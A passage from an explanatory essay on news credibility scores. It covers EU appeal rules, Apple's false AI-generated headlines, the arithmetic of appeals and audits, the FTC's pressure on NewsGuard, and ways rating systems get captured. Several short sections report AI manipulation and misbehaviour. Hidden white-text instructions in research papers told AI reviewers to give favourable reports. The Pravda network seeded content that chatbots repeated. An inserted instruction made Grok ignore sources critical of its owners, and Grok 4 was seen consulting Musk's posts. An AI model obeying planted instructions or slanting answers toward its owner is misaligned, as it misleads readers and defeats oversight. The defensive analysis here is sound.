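The Act's rules probably wouldn't apply to a browser's credibility scores, because the Act mainly covers services that host other people's content and, as the previous section noted, a browser only displays it. Article 17 also covers only restrictions that a service imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms, and a newspaper's website hasn't agreed to any terms with the reader's browser.

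The answer changes with the product, even when the same company makes them all:

| Situation | Do the appeal rules apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A social network labels a post and shows it to fewer people | Yes | Demotion is a listed restriction |
| A social network adds a label and changes nothing else | Unclear, probably not | The post is as visible as before |
| An app store removes a newspaper's app because of a low score | Yes | The store hosts the app for its publisher |
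| A search engine shows a score beside a link | Probably not | The appeal rules cover online platforms, which the Act defines separately from search engines |
| A browser or phone shows a score on a web page | Almost certainly not | It hosts nothing for the publisher |

Companies already disagree about the second row. Platforms send statements of reasons to a public EU database, and Facebook has filed some for labels, but most companies treat labels as outside the rule. Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens, which hide a post until the reader taps through. A social network could therefore avoid an appeal by replacing its warning screen with an icon.

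AI assistants are harder to place under existing law. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, point out that the Digital Services Act focuses on content from users, while the EU's AI Act focuses on the safety of a product before its release. An AI answer inside a search engine, a chatbot tied to a company's other services and a standalone app can therefore face different rules even when they do much the same job. If any of them rates a publisher wrongly, the error is in the company's own output, and the publisher has no uploaded post to restore.

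### Apple's false headlines

Apple's news alerts show what happens to a complaint when a device maker has no appeal procedure. In late 2024, the company's AI condensed notifications on recent iPhones into short summaries. Like a default credibility score, these summaries put software's words beside a publisher's name on the lock screen, though they didn't judge whether a story was true.

One summary of a BBC alert falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Another summary merged three *New York Times* articles into a single alert that wrongly reported the arrest of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, according to CNN's *Apple is pulling its AI-generated notifications for news after generating fake headlines* (2025). The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

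The BBC complained about Apple's AI news summaries in December, but Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make the AI's role clearer (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). Critics said a clearer notice would still leave false headlines on the screen. In mid-January Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Silicon Republic reported that the feature would return with italic type, a notice that it was still in testing, and an option to turn it off for individual apps from the lock screen.

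The pause was effective and fast by the standards of European dispute bodies, but slow for news, because the false headline about Mangione had caused its harm within a day. The pause also did nothing for people who had already read the headline. The BBC, which made the complaint, could report the dispute on its own news programmes. A local paper with the same evidence would probably have waited longer for a pause.

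The technology made it difficult to know how many headlines were wrong. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, understood that a small model on the phone itself wrote the summaries. If so, the summaries could vary with the alerts waiting on each phone, and a publisher would learn of a mistake only when a reader sent a screenshot. A credibility score computed on the device would have the same problem.

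### How many mistakes can appeals correct?

Suppose a scorer rates 10 million new items a day and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300,000 mistakes a day. If people appeal 1% of those mistakes and file as many unfounded appeals, reviewers have 6,000 cases to decide each day. At ten minutes a case, that takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if the reviewers decide every case correctly, they fix 3,000 mistakes and leave the other 297,000, or 99%, in place.

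A large phone maker could easily afford 125 reviewers, or the 175 needed to cover weekends. It could then truthfully announce that it answered every appeal the same day and granted half of them, but those figures would not include the other 297,000 mistakes.

Ten minutes is also long by industry standards. Commercial moderators typically review hundreds of items a day and decide each in seconds (Blackwell, 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*). At 30 seconds a case, six or seven people could clear the same 6,000 appeals, and the company's statistics would look just as good. Requiring human review therefore does little unless the rules also cover how much time and evidence reviewers have.

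Appeals also come mostly from people whose items were flagged. If 2% of the 10 million items are false and the scorer is equally accurate on true and false ones, it wrongly flags 294,000 true items and misses 6,000 false ones. Publishers of the missed items have no reason to appeal. A scorer that learned only from successful appeals would therefore gradually become more lenient, especially towards the people who appeal most. The European rules partly correct for this by letting people who report a post appeal when the platform leaves it up. Nearly 5,000 of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes were of this kind.

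Random audits find mistakes that nobody appeals. At the same ten minutes per rating, about 42 reviewers could check 2,000 randomly chosen ratings a day. At a 3% error rate, they would find around 60 mistakes a day, or about 1,800 a month, which they could sort by cause. If a tenth of all mistakes came from one fault, such as flagging articles that quote a rumour in order to debunk it, fixing that fault would prevent 30,000 mistakes a day, ten times as many as the appeals correct. Two people should check each audited item separately, since even professional fact-checkers often disagree.

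A purely random sample gives auditors little evidence about small groups. If one item in 500 is in Slovak, auditors who sample 2,000 items a day will see about four. Appeals help by showing auditors where to look. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech, most of it in Slovak, that platforms' automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases where it saw the content. An auditor who noticed that pattern would sample more Slovak content.

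The Digital Services Act requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and it requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. Those audits check compliance with the Act, so a similar rule for devices would also need to require checks of individual ratings.

### One appeal, step by step

Suppose that at nine in the morning phones begin marking a local newspaper's true report of a chemical leak as "likely false".

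A newspaper has to know about a rating before it can appeal. When the model runs on readers' phones, its provider doesn't know which labels have appeared, and it shouldn't collect people's reading histories to find out. The provider could instead run the same model on its own servers over new articles from any site that has registered an email address, and email the editor when a score is low. A public page where anyone can look up an article's score would serve sites that haven't registered. Because phones carry different versions of the model, the provider would have to check articles against each version in use.

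The message to the editor should give reasons she can answer, rather than only a label such as "low credibility." For example, if the message is "The article says that the plant closed the road, but the council's website says the road is open," she can reply that the council hasn't updated its page.

The scorer also has to keep a copy of the article exactly as the model read it, along with the model's version, the threshold for showing a label and any evidence the model retrieved. By noon the newspaper will have rewritten its report, and the council will have corrected its page. Chrome, as described earlier, can replace its built-in model without notice. Without these records, a reviewer would be testing a different article with a different model, and might find nothing wrong.

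The person who decides an appeal should not work for the scorer. The European rules offer a reasonable template, since members of dispute bodies can't receive pay that depends on who wins. Their main weakness showed at Appeals Centre Europe, where in most cases the platform didn't supply the content and the user got a default decision that the platform could ignore. On a phone, the label should come off automatically if the scorer doesn't hand over the frozen copy by the deadline. The reviewer's decision about the label should bind the scorer. American lawmakers might not be able to impose this, for the free-speech reasons in the previous section, but a phone maker could write it into its contract with the scorer.

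An appeal over a news item needs a first decision within hours, as the comparison with credit reports showed. It is harder to decide what readers should see until then. If an appeal removes the label at once, every hoax site will appeal automatically. If the label stays, an honest publisher loses most of its readers for that story. The best compromise is probably to change the label to "disputed" during the appeal, with a link to the publisher's reply, and to suspend this option for sites that repeatedly lose appeals. Google's 30-day block on repeat offenders is a rough version of this suspension.

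When a newspaper wins an appeal, the correction has to reach every phone. The next version of the model could take weeks, so the scorer should send a list of overrides that phones check before showing a label. With a 32-byte code for each item, 3,000 corrections a day would take up about 96 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. The code should identify the article's address and its main claims. If it depended on the exact text, fixing a comma would bring the label back. Using only the address would let a dishonest site win its appeal and then replace the article.

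Finally, people who saw a wrong label should find out when it is corrected. The phone can check the overrides against the private list of past labels suggested earlier, so the scorer never learns who read what. These notices would be too rare to be a nuisance. Someone who sees 100 scored items a day sees about three wrong ratings, and if appeals correct 1% of them, that person would get a notice about once a month.

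### Appeals written and judged by software

Writing an appeal used to take an hour, which kept the number of appeals down. AI systems can now write one in seconds and tell people where to send it. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, rose by 54% in 2025 to 3,490. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025 with European Commission* attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help.

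In the example above, the scorer flags 294,000 true items and 194,000 false ones each day. If software appealed against every flag, the company would need about 10,000 reviewers to handle the 488,000 daily cases. Yet 60% of those appeals would be justified, so their volume would mostly show that the scorer was issuing too many warnings. The cheapest remedy would be to raise the threshold for a warning.

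Some appeals will be spam. A network of hoax sites, for example, could file thousands of differently worded appeals over the same story. The scorer can group appeals by the claim in dispute and decide them together. The Digital Services Act already lets platforms refuse out-of-court dispute settlement if a settlement body has resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. A fee for each appeal would also deter spam, but it would hurt the smallest publishers most, and they gain the most from AI that can draft a competent appeal for free.

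Companies will want AI to judge the appeals as well. It could sort them, for instance by checking whether a publisher has sent new evidence or the label was on the wrong page. Letting it reject appeals is riskier, because Full Fact's tests found that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A safer rule would let software grant an appeal but leave every refusal to a person. Hoax sites would then write appeals to fool the reviewing model, so auditors would have to check a sample of the appeals it granted.

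If a second model can reliably spot the first one's mistakes from the article alone, the company should run it before the label appears. On appeal, a reviewer, whether human or automated, is most useful when the publisher supplies information that neither model had, such as a recording of the interview or the fire brigade's phone number.

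## How can a rating system be captured?

A rating system is captured when a party with a stake in the ratings gains control of them. Governments, owners, clients and rated publishers can all do this in different ways, and a default score on every phone would give them a single target. Appeals and audits can correct a scorer's honest mistakes, but they are much less useful against capture.

### Pressure through a scorer's customers

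The best-documented government attempt to capture a rating system targeted NewsGuard, mainly through its customers. NewsGuard licenses its ratings to advertisers that don't want to pay for space beside hoaxes. Advertisers buy most online ads through software, and an average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard. Advertisers can't check each site themselves, so most leave that to agencies.

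Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website with low NewsGuard ratings, began campaigning against the company in 2022. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard and another rater, the Global Disinformation Index, had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. In an interview that April, Ferguson said that an investigation costs its target a lot of money even if the agency loses, so the easiest course is to obey.

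On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand's 31 sections covered the company's records since its founding in 2018, including the documents behind its ratings, reporters' notes, financial reports and customers' names. NewsGuard handed over about 41,000 pages and says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from advertising clients.

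The FTC was also reviewing a merger between two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. In June it proposed to allow the deal if Omnicom stopped steering clients' advertising according to publishers' political viewpoints. Newsmax complained that this would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The final order, in September, extended "viewpoints" to cover views on whether news reporting is true, and also barred steering based on adherence to journalistic standards. The FTC (2025) said it had changed the order in response to public comments. NewsGuard says the only comments asking for such a change came from Newsmax and groups it funds, though the FTC also cites one from GB News, a British broadcaster. NewsGuard also wrongly claims in its complaint that the FTC removed the wording about political viewpoints. The published order keeps that wording and adds to it.

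In January 2026 FTC staff narrowed the demand to five sections and excluded individual subscribers. NewsGuard thought the rest, which still covered its business customers and its methods, was as intrusive as before. It asked the FTC to cancel the demand and in February sued in federal court. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, wrote the decision rejecting the request, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He therefore ruled on whether his own public statements showed a motive to retaliate, and found that they didn't.

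On 15 April the FTC and eight states sued three more agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and filed settlements with them. The FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". It also said the settlements' conditions were materially identical to Omnicom's, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Havas, the last of the big agency groups, later accepted a similar order, which the FTC approved 1–0 with its other commissioner recused.

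NewsGuard still wanted an injunction against the Omnicom condition. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich doubted at a hearing that the company could show irreparable harm. She denied the injunction in April for that reason but left NewsGuard free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed immediately. On 6 October 2026 the appeals court judges also pressed its lawyer about harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The Press Freedom Tracker lists the case as ongoing.

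No official changed a score, and NewsGuard kept publishing. But the FTC had persuaded the companies that buy most American advertising space not to use such ratings on their own initiative. Omnicom wanted its merger approved and had little reason to defend a supplier's free speech. NewsGuard had more at stake, but because the order doesn't bind it, it had to prove indirect harm. It says one long-standing client declined to renew after the Omnicom order, citing a need for caution.

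### What the agencies agreed to

The terms are narrower than NewsGuard's word for them, "blacklist". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media-buying business for ten years, draws these lines:

| What the agency might do | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Agree with rival agencies to avoid a publisher's news or commentary | No |
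| Decide by itself to avoid sites that a rater calls unreliable | No |
| Use a rater's list because a client expressly asks for it | Yes |
| Offer that client's list to another client | No |
| Avoid fraudulent content | Yes |

An advertiser can still use NewsGuard's ratings, but only if it knows about them and asks. The order also requires WPP to tell the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' politically based exclusion lists. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* explains that Omnicom must supply a similar count for four years.

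The FTC's case rests on the first row. According to the law firm Proskauer, the FTC's April complaint alleges that from 2018 the six biggest agency groups adopted common standards for "brand safety" instead of competing over them. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) quotes the FTC's charge that sites with "misinformation" fell below a shared floor and risked losing all eligibility for advertising. If this is true, a publisher with an unfair rating could not just find an agency with a better one. Rivals who agree to boycott someone can break antitrust law even when the ratings they rely on are accurate.

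Ferguson also answers the claim of retaliation. NewsGuard's demand was one of 17 still outstanding in the investigation, and others went to agencies, trade associations and advocacy groups. Another rater's demand had 29 sections, compared with 31 in NewsGuard's. NewsGuard did not say that it had changed anything it published, and every investigation costs its target money. These are fair points, but a broad investigation can still have a political motive, because it may target a whole field of work that the chairman dislikes.

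No court has tested the boycott theory against the agencies, which settled without admitting anything. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, which would make it an unlikely hub for a conspiracy. It also argues that a ruling in X's suit over an advertising boycott undercuts the theory, according to MLex's *NewsGuard says ad boycotts don't create injury* (2026).

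The table's second row is harder to justify. A charge of collusion supports a ban on agreements between agencies, but it doesn't support banning one agency from deciding alone that it prefers accurate news sites, unless any widely used rating counts as coordination. By that reasoning, a film distributor that relied on a popular critic would also be coordinating.

### Are the ratings biased?

The underlying accusation is that NewsGuard marks down conservative outlets. A House committee staff report said that NewsGuard and similar organisations steered advertising money through "an unavoidable partisan lens". The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, calculated that left-leaning outlets score more than 20 points higher on average than right-leaning ones.

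In response to accusations of bias, NewsGuard points out that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, the conservative *Washington Examiner* above the liberal *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* above *Daily Kos*. It also says that within a few months, one group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them.

Neither kind of evidence settles the question. As with Grok and PolitiFact, a gap in averages could reflect a real difference in accuracy. NewsGuard chose its three pairs from 12,765 rated websites, so the pairs show only that a conservative outlet can outscore a liberal one. A careless rater would receive complaints from both sides, just as a fair one would. The matched tests described at the end of this section would be better evidence, but nobody in the litigation seems to have run one.

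### The case that Media Matters won

Courts gave Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, much better protection. In November 2023 it reported that X was showing big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Courts blocked both demands. The FTC sent Media Matters a demand on the same day it sent one to NewsGuard.

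Media Matters sued within weeks, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The FTC asked for a stay, but the D.C. Circuit denied it in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), with one judge dissenting. When the same court heard the FTC's appeal on 13 April 2026, its judges "tore into" the agency's lawyer, according to Dreid's *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. In a May settlement, the FTC promised not to send a comparable demand, according to Mondaq.

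Two differences explain much of the contrast with NewsGuard. Media Matters could point to a particular article that had angered officials. NewsGuard publishes ratings continuously, so Ferguson could argue that NewsGuard hadn't identified any speech for the FTC to retaliate against. Media Matters also sued after about a month, while NewsGuard negotiated for more than seven months, and the FTC withdrew its demand before a judge could rule on whether it was lawful. A small scorer that receives such a demand should probably sue early, if it can afford to.

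Court challenges are slow, so a scorer also needs customers that a regulator can't reach all at once. The scorer can limit the damage from a demand for records by keeping as little data as possible about individual readers.

### When the government pays

Critics of the rating firms say that an earlier administration had already captured them by funding them. In December 2023 two conservative outlets, the *Daily Wire* and the *Federalist*, joined the state of Texas in suing the State Department. They alleged that its Global Engagement Center, set up to counter foreign propaganda, had funded NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index and promoted tools like theirs to technology companies. The outlets said they lost advertising because of the ratings, and argued that the government was therefore suppressing American news through a contractor. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the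 case. The centre closed that December.

The grants were small, about $25,000 for NewsGuard and $100,000 for the Index. NewsGuard says its government work was about foreign disinformation, and it is hard to believe that $25,000 bought a rating of the *Federalist*. But an official endorsement may be worth more than the grant if it persuades a platform or an agency to sign up.

Consortium News, the left-leaning site whose suit against NewsGuard failed, complained about the company's Pentagon contract, worth about $750,000. So outlets on both sides of American politics have accused NewsGuard of working for the government. A scorer could avoid this suspicion by refusing government money, or at least by publishing each contract in full with a statement of what the work covered.

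### The owner's instructions

The owner of a rating system can capture it without a subpoena or a contract. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at how it reached its answer. They found that its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before every conversation, included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

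The instruction removed evidence without telling Grok to say anything false. When asked about either man, Grok would search, find nothing against him and accurately report that. Capture might work the same way in a credibility score that searches for evidence. A publisher whose story relied on the excluded sources would get a low rating for lack of support, and the explanation under the label would look reasonable.

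The sentence that one employee added to the prompt took effect for every user at once. Changing a newspaper's editorial line usually requires the cooperation of editors and reporters, some of whom will object or talk to a rival paper. At NewsGuard, several people work on each rating. A company that relies on a model has no such check unless it creates one, for example by requiring two people to approve each change to the prompt and keeping a record of the changes.

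In May 2025, a second unauthorised change to Grok's prompt made it bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then began publishing its prompts, which is a real but incomplete safeguard. In July, the software developer Willison asked the new Grok 4 for its view on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's posts, though nothing in the published prompt told it to. Training can give a model a preference for its owner's opinions that outsiders can't find by reading its prompt, so testers also have to examine its answers.

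Owners can also have interests outside the scoring company. Publicis, one of the agency groups that settled with the FTC, was an early investor in NewsGuard. A list can also depend almost entirely on one small reviewing site, as in the CRED-1 example, so whoever bought that site could change the scores on every device that used the list.

### Who pays for the ratings

Bond-rating agencies are the usual warning that paying clients can capture a rating system. Investors once paid the agencies by subscription, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies and governments whose bonds they rated, partly because subscribers could easily photocopy the ratings and share them. An issuer can take its business to whichever agency rates its bonds most favorably. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, the year before the financial crisis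 began.

Ratings tend to be too generous when the rated party pays for them. NewsGuard avoids this strongest incentive to flatter publishers because its income comes from subscriptions and licences bought by people who use the ratings, and the publishers it rates pay nothing. But the buyers have preferences too. An advertiser that wrongly drops one honest site from a campaign running on 44,000 sites loses almost nothing, while one that appears on a propaganda site may end up in the news. In 2019, according to NewsGuard, the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site controlled by the Kremlin. Ratings paid for by cautious buyers may be too harsh, because these buyers will tolerate some honest sites being rated as unreliable.

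A company that sells ratings also has a reason to make the problem of untrustworthy sites look large. NewsGuard and the measurement company Comscore estimated in 2021 that $2.6 billion of advertising a year went unintentionally to such sites. The estimate may be right, but NewsGuard sells ratings that advertisers can use to avoid those sites, so it had an interest in a high figure.

AI companies create a different conflict of interest. R Street's *A First Amendment Win* notes that NewsGuard sells its data to AI developers. NewsGuard also publishes tests of how often their chatbots repeat false claims. A developer could hope for gentler treatment after buying a licence, or fear worse treatment if it refuses. There is no evidence that either has happened, but this is closer to the bond-rating arrangement than anything in NewsGuard's advertising business, because the client is also the rated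 party.

Credibility scores, like credit ratings, are easy to copy, so subscriptions may never support a large scorer, and a few big clients will matter more. American regulators don't let a credit rating agency rate an issuer that commissions the rating and supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. A scorer could easily adopt a similar cap on revenue from any one client. But two companies make the software for nearly all phones, so a scorer hired to provide a default label would exceed the cap immediately.

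### How rated parties game a score

Published criteria help honest publishers improve, but dishonest ones can use them to learn what to fake. Four of NewsGuard's nine criteria concern disclosure and are worth 25 points. A hoax site that scored zero could reach 25 by naming an owner and an editor, adding bylines and labelling its advertisements, without correcting any stories. That is still far below the 60 it needs to avoid an "unreliable" rating, and NewsGuard gives 40 points to accuracy and responsible reporting, which are harder to fake. Some of the 2,000 sites that NewsGuard says it has helped improve may only have learned how to raise their scores. Checking whether they stopped publishing false stories would help show this.

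Other tricks exploit someone else's reputation. From 2022, a Russian operation known as Doppelganger copied the designs of *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and the *Guardian* at addresses that closely resembled the real ones. A score attached to the exact address doesn't carry over to the copy, but a model judging a page by its appearance might mistake the copy for the original. An operator can also buy a site's reputation. A businessman acquired the address of The Hairpin, a respected American women's site that had closed, and refilled it with articles written by AI. A scorer should therefore treat a change of ownership as the start of a new record.

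A rating system can also be captured through its raters. In the earlier Community Notes example, a good note with 60 ratings had a note term of 0.43 and needed 0.40 to be displayed. If four accounts, two from each camp, marked it unhelpful, the term would fall to about 0.39. The accounts would first have to build rating histories that placed them in opposite camps, which takes time but little money. X applies further checks that may catch some of this manipulation, and because its data are public, outsiders can search for accounts that always vote together. They could not do this for an app that kept its ratings private.

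The material being rated can contain instructions that manipulate an automated scorer. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, telling AI reviewers to give a favourable report. A web page could carry similar instructions for a credibility model. Developers can guard against this by removing text that a human reader wouldn't see and by designing the scorer never to treat words on the page as commands.

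Planting evidence is a subtler way to capture a rating system. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites, republishes Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and published millions of articles in 2024. Few people read them, and researchers suspect they are meant mainly for software. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. However, NewsGuard sells protection against this kind of manipulation, and NPR's more recent test, mentioned earlier, found that assistants handled foreign propaganda surprisingly well.

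The risk is greatest for obscure claims, where the planted pages may be the only ones a search can find. A system that counts how many sites support a claim would rate such a claim as widely supported. It should count independent origins instead, so that 150 copies of one article count as one source. If nothing reliable remains, it should report that it found no evidence.

### One company that reaches every phone

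All these parties would find a default score easier to influence than today's products, because they would only have to persuade the device gatekeeper. American officials have already tried this. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who was about to become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the chief executives of Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. He accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" with technology companies and said the cartel must be dismantled. Microsoft had built NewsGuard's ratings into its phone browser in 2019. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the technology industry, pressed the company over its support for a NewsGuard media-literacy programme, and in February 2025 his committee announced that Microsoft had disavowed it.

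Neither official needed a court order. A phone maker sells many products that depend on regulators' goodwill, and a credibility score would earn it little or nothing. The easiest way to end an argument would be to drop the score or quietly raise a few outlets' ratings. Outside the United States, such a demand may be legally binding. At the end of 2016, Apple removed the *New York Times* apps from its Chinese store after the authorities said the apps broke local rules. A government with that power could ask for a different list of reliable sources in its own country, and a company that already varies its software by region could easily comply.

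A company can publish every official request about its ratings, along with its response, to make giving in to one more embarrassing. Letting users replace the scorer is a stronger protection, because a government or an owner would then have to capture several scorers at once.

### How an outsider could detect capture

Capture usually leaves traces, but outsiders can find them only if the scorer publishes past scores as well as current ones. For a list of websites, this means a public archive. For a model, the scorer could run every new version on the same set of several thousand articles and release the results. If one group of outlets drops 15 points between two versions while the rest don't change, the scorer should have to explain why.

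A log of the date, reason and approver of each change to the criteria, prompt, source list and threshold would make it easier to check why a score changed. A score that rises a week after a publisher complains may reflect a fair correction, and the log should include the new evidence. If a score rises a week after a senator's letter and the log contains no evidence to support the change, capture is the more likely explanation.

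Matched tests can catch bias that nobody wrote down. A tester submits each of 500 articles twice, once under the name of a left-leaning outlet and once under the name of a right-leaning outlet with a similar record of accuracy. The records need to be similar because a good scorer takes a source's history into account. Suppose the label differs for 40 articles, and the right-leaning name gets the worse label for 30 of them. If the scorer had no political preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tests. The tester should also compare the rating system's owner, its business partners and its rivals in the same way. Such a test could have exposed Grok's February instruction even if nobody had seen the prompt.

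Funding is the simplest thing to disclose, and today's scorers could publish it at once. A useful statement would list the scorer's investors, every government contract and any client that supplies more than a tenth of revenue, and identify which of them the scorer also rates. A phone maker would also have to disclose whether it runs a news service, sells advertising or has a case pending before a regulator that has complained about the scores.

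## Who should control the scores on a device?

Letting users replace the scorer makes capture harder, but somebody still has to decide which scorers a phone offers and which one runs by default. The five main candidates are the device maker, a public body, competing independent raters, a crowd, and each user. They would handle the same mistake very differently, as an invented case shows.

The *Harbour Gazette* is a three-person news site that has covered a port town accurately for nine years. In the spring it moved to a new web address. Six days before the town elects a mayor, it correctly reports that the county has moved two polling stations. About 10,000 people would normally see the story. A scorer finds no history for the new address and marks the site "unreliable".

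### The maker of the device

In the simplest arrangement, Apple or Google picks or builds one scorer, and the phone shows that scorer's labels in the browser, the news app and notifications. Few people defend this in principle, but it is what would happen if a company just shipped the feature.

A large company's main advantage is its money and staff. The Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama (*The Future of Platform Power*, 2021) wants to take control of political content away from the big platforms, but he accepts that they should keep filtering pornography, graphic violence and incitement because the work is complex and costly.

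The social network Bluesky publishes a log of every label its moderators apply, which gives a rare chance to measure a default labeller. Its own moderation service covers nearly 40 million users unless they change their settings. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) checked 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones by hand. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but the service had caught only 22.2% of the posts they considered harmful in the random sample. Most of its labels mark sexual content, which software recognises quickly. The median "porn" label appeared after 7.1 seconds, and the median "rude" label after 8.4 days. Judging a news story is more like judging rudeness, so a default credibility score would probably be wrong more often.

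With one default scorer, all 10,000 of the *Gazette*'s readers see the warning. A single correction could clear it from every phone, but only if the editor can reach somebody willing to make it. Site owners who wrote to Apple about Safari's fraud warnings had trouble doing that. The company behind the scorer also has its own interests in an election week. Its safest move might be to switch off scores for political stories, as Apple switched off its AI news summaries. That would help both the *Gazette* and any hoax site publishing false polling times.

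### A public body

Few people in democracies propose an official truth score, and an American government that forced phones to display one would probably lose in court. The more serious proposals would have a public or chartered body set standards for the companies. Melford's *If we want a better information ecosystem, focus on who controls it* (2026) compares fact-checking and labelling, which concentrate on content, to telling every household to boil its drinking water. She wants governments to require audits of platforms' ranking algorithms and a real choice of ranking for users. Her argument is striking because her own organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, is a rater.

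*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a standard for what AI systems assert, leaving people's own speech alone. Developers would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. New institutions would test systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. The standard suits an automated scorer because it doesn't depend on what a model knew or intended, the question that makes defamation law hard to apply. The *Gazette*'s label would fail this standard if the old address redirected to the new one and the county's website confirmed the move, since a competent scorer would have checked both.

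Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. A body that can fine a scorer for giving one site a low score can influence how the scorer rates every other site. In the port town, the mayor's party might run the government that appoints the body.

Certifying how a newsroom works gives officials much less power to abuse. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, publishes a standard on matters such as disclosing owners and correcting errors. Outside auditors check whether an outlet meets it, and nobody rules on individual stories. That limits abuse, but it also means an outlet can pass the audit and still publish a false story. An audit also takes money and staff time, so uncertified small sites could look worse beside certified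 large ones, much as unmarked true headlines did in the experiment with "TRUE" stamps.

If the *Gazette* had a certificate, the error might never occur, because the certificate would belong to the organisation and could move with it to the new address. Without one, it would have strong appeal rights, but a decision would probably come too late, since Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. Faster decisions are possible, as French law has since 2018 given judges 48 hours to rule on requests to stop the mass spread of false stories before national elections. But a judge deciding that quickly has little time to test the evidence, and in the *Gazette*'s case one of the candidates might be a party.

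### Competing raters

If several organisations rated the same sites, no single one could ruin a publisher. The phone could show their ratings side by side or use the majority rating. If three raters each got 5% of sites wrong, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong about only 0.7% of sites. But raters often share sources. If half of each rater's mistakes came from a list they all used, the majority would be wrong about at least 2.5% of sites.

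NewsGuard is the best-known rater of this kind, and newer ones rate individual claims. IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) describes Veracity, a tool from a Montreal research team that scores a claim from 0% to 100% and lists its sources. The Canadian Senate added it to senators' resources in May 2026. Veracity probably wouldn't help the *Gazette*, because it rates major media higher than little-known websites. Its source ratings are also fixed and come from earlier research, so a site that moves to a new address might have no rating. Veracity runs on Meta's Llama 3.3, which the team can instruct but doesn't control. A test in English found sources that the same test in French missed.

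The main weakness of independent raters is their limited reach. Even NewsGuard may not have rated a three-person site in a port town, and few readers install a rater. If 1% of the *Gazette*'s 10,000 readers have one that makes this mistake, 100 people see the wrong label. The other 9,900 don't see it, but they would also get no warning about a hoax. A careful rater asks for comment before publishing a low score, which might have prevented the error.

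### A crowd

If a crowd of users assesses credibility, nobody has to appoint a judge. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has sketched a version of Community Notes that would put notes beside misleading content anywhere on the web. A phone could display them through the browser.

In the *Gazette*'s case, residents who have walked past the old polling station are a better source than any model. But X's algorithm sorts raters by viewpoint and does not use their location, and a small town may not have ten willing raters from both camps. Notes are also slow, and the *Gazette*'s opponents could block a correct one by voting it down.

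One way to favour knowledgeable people is to give more weight to those with good records. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with 100 AI agents, 70 of which started on the wrong side of a scientific question. Groups that weighted agents by their records found the right answer faster than groups that counted every vote equally. However, an agent's record improved when the option it backed gained support, whether or not the option was true. He, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated manipulation could therefore defeat the system.

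### A provider that the user picks

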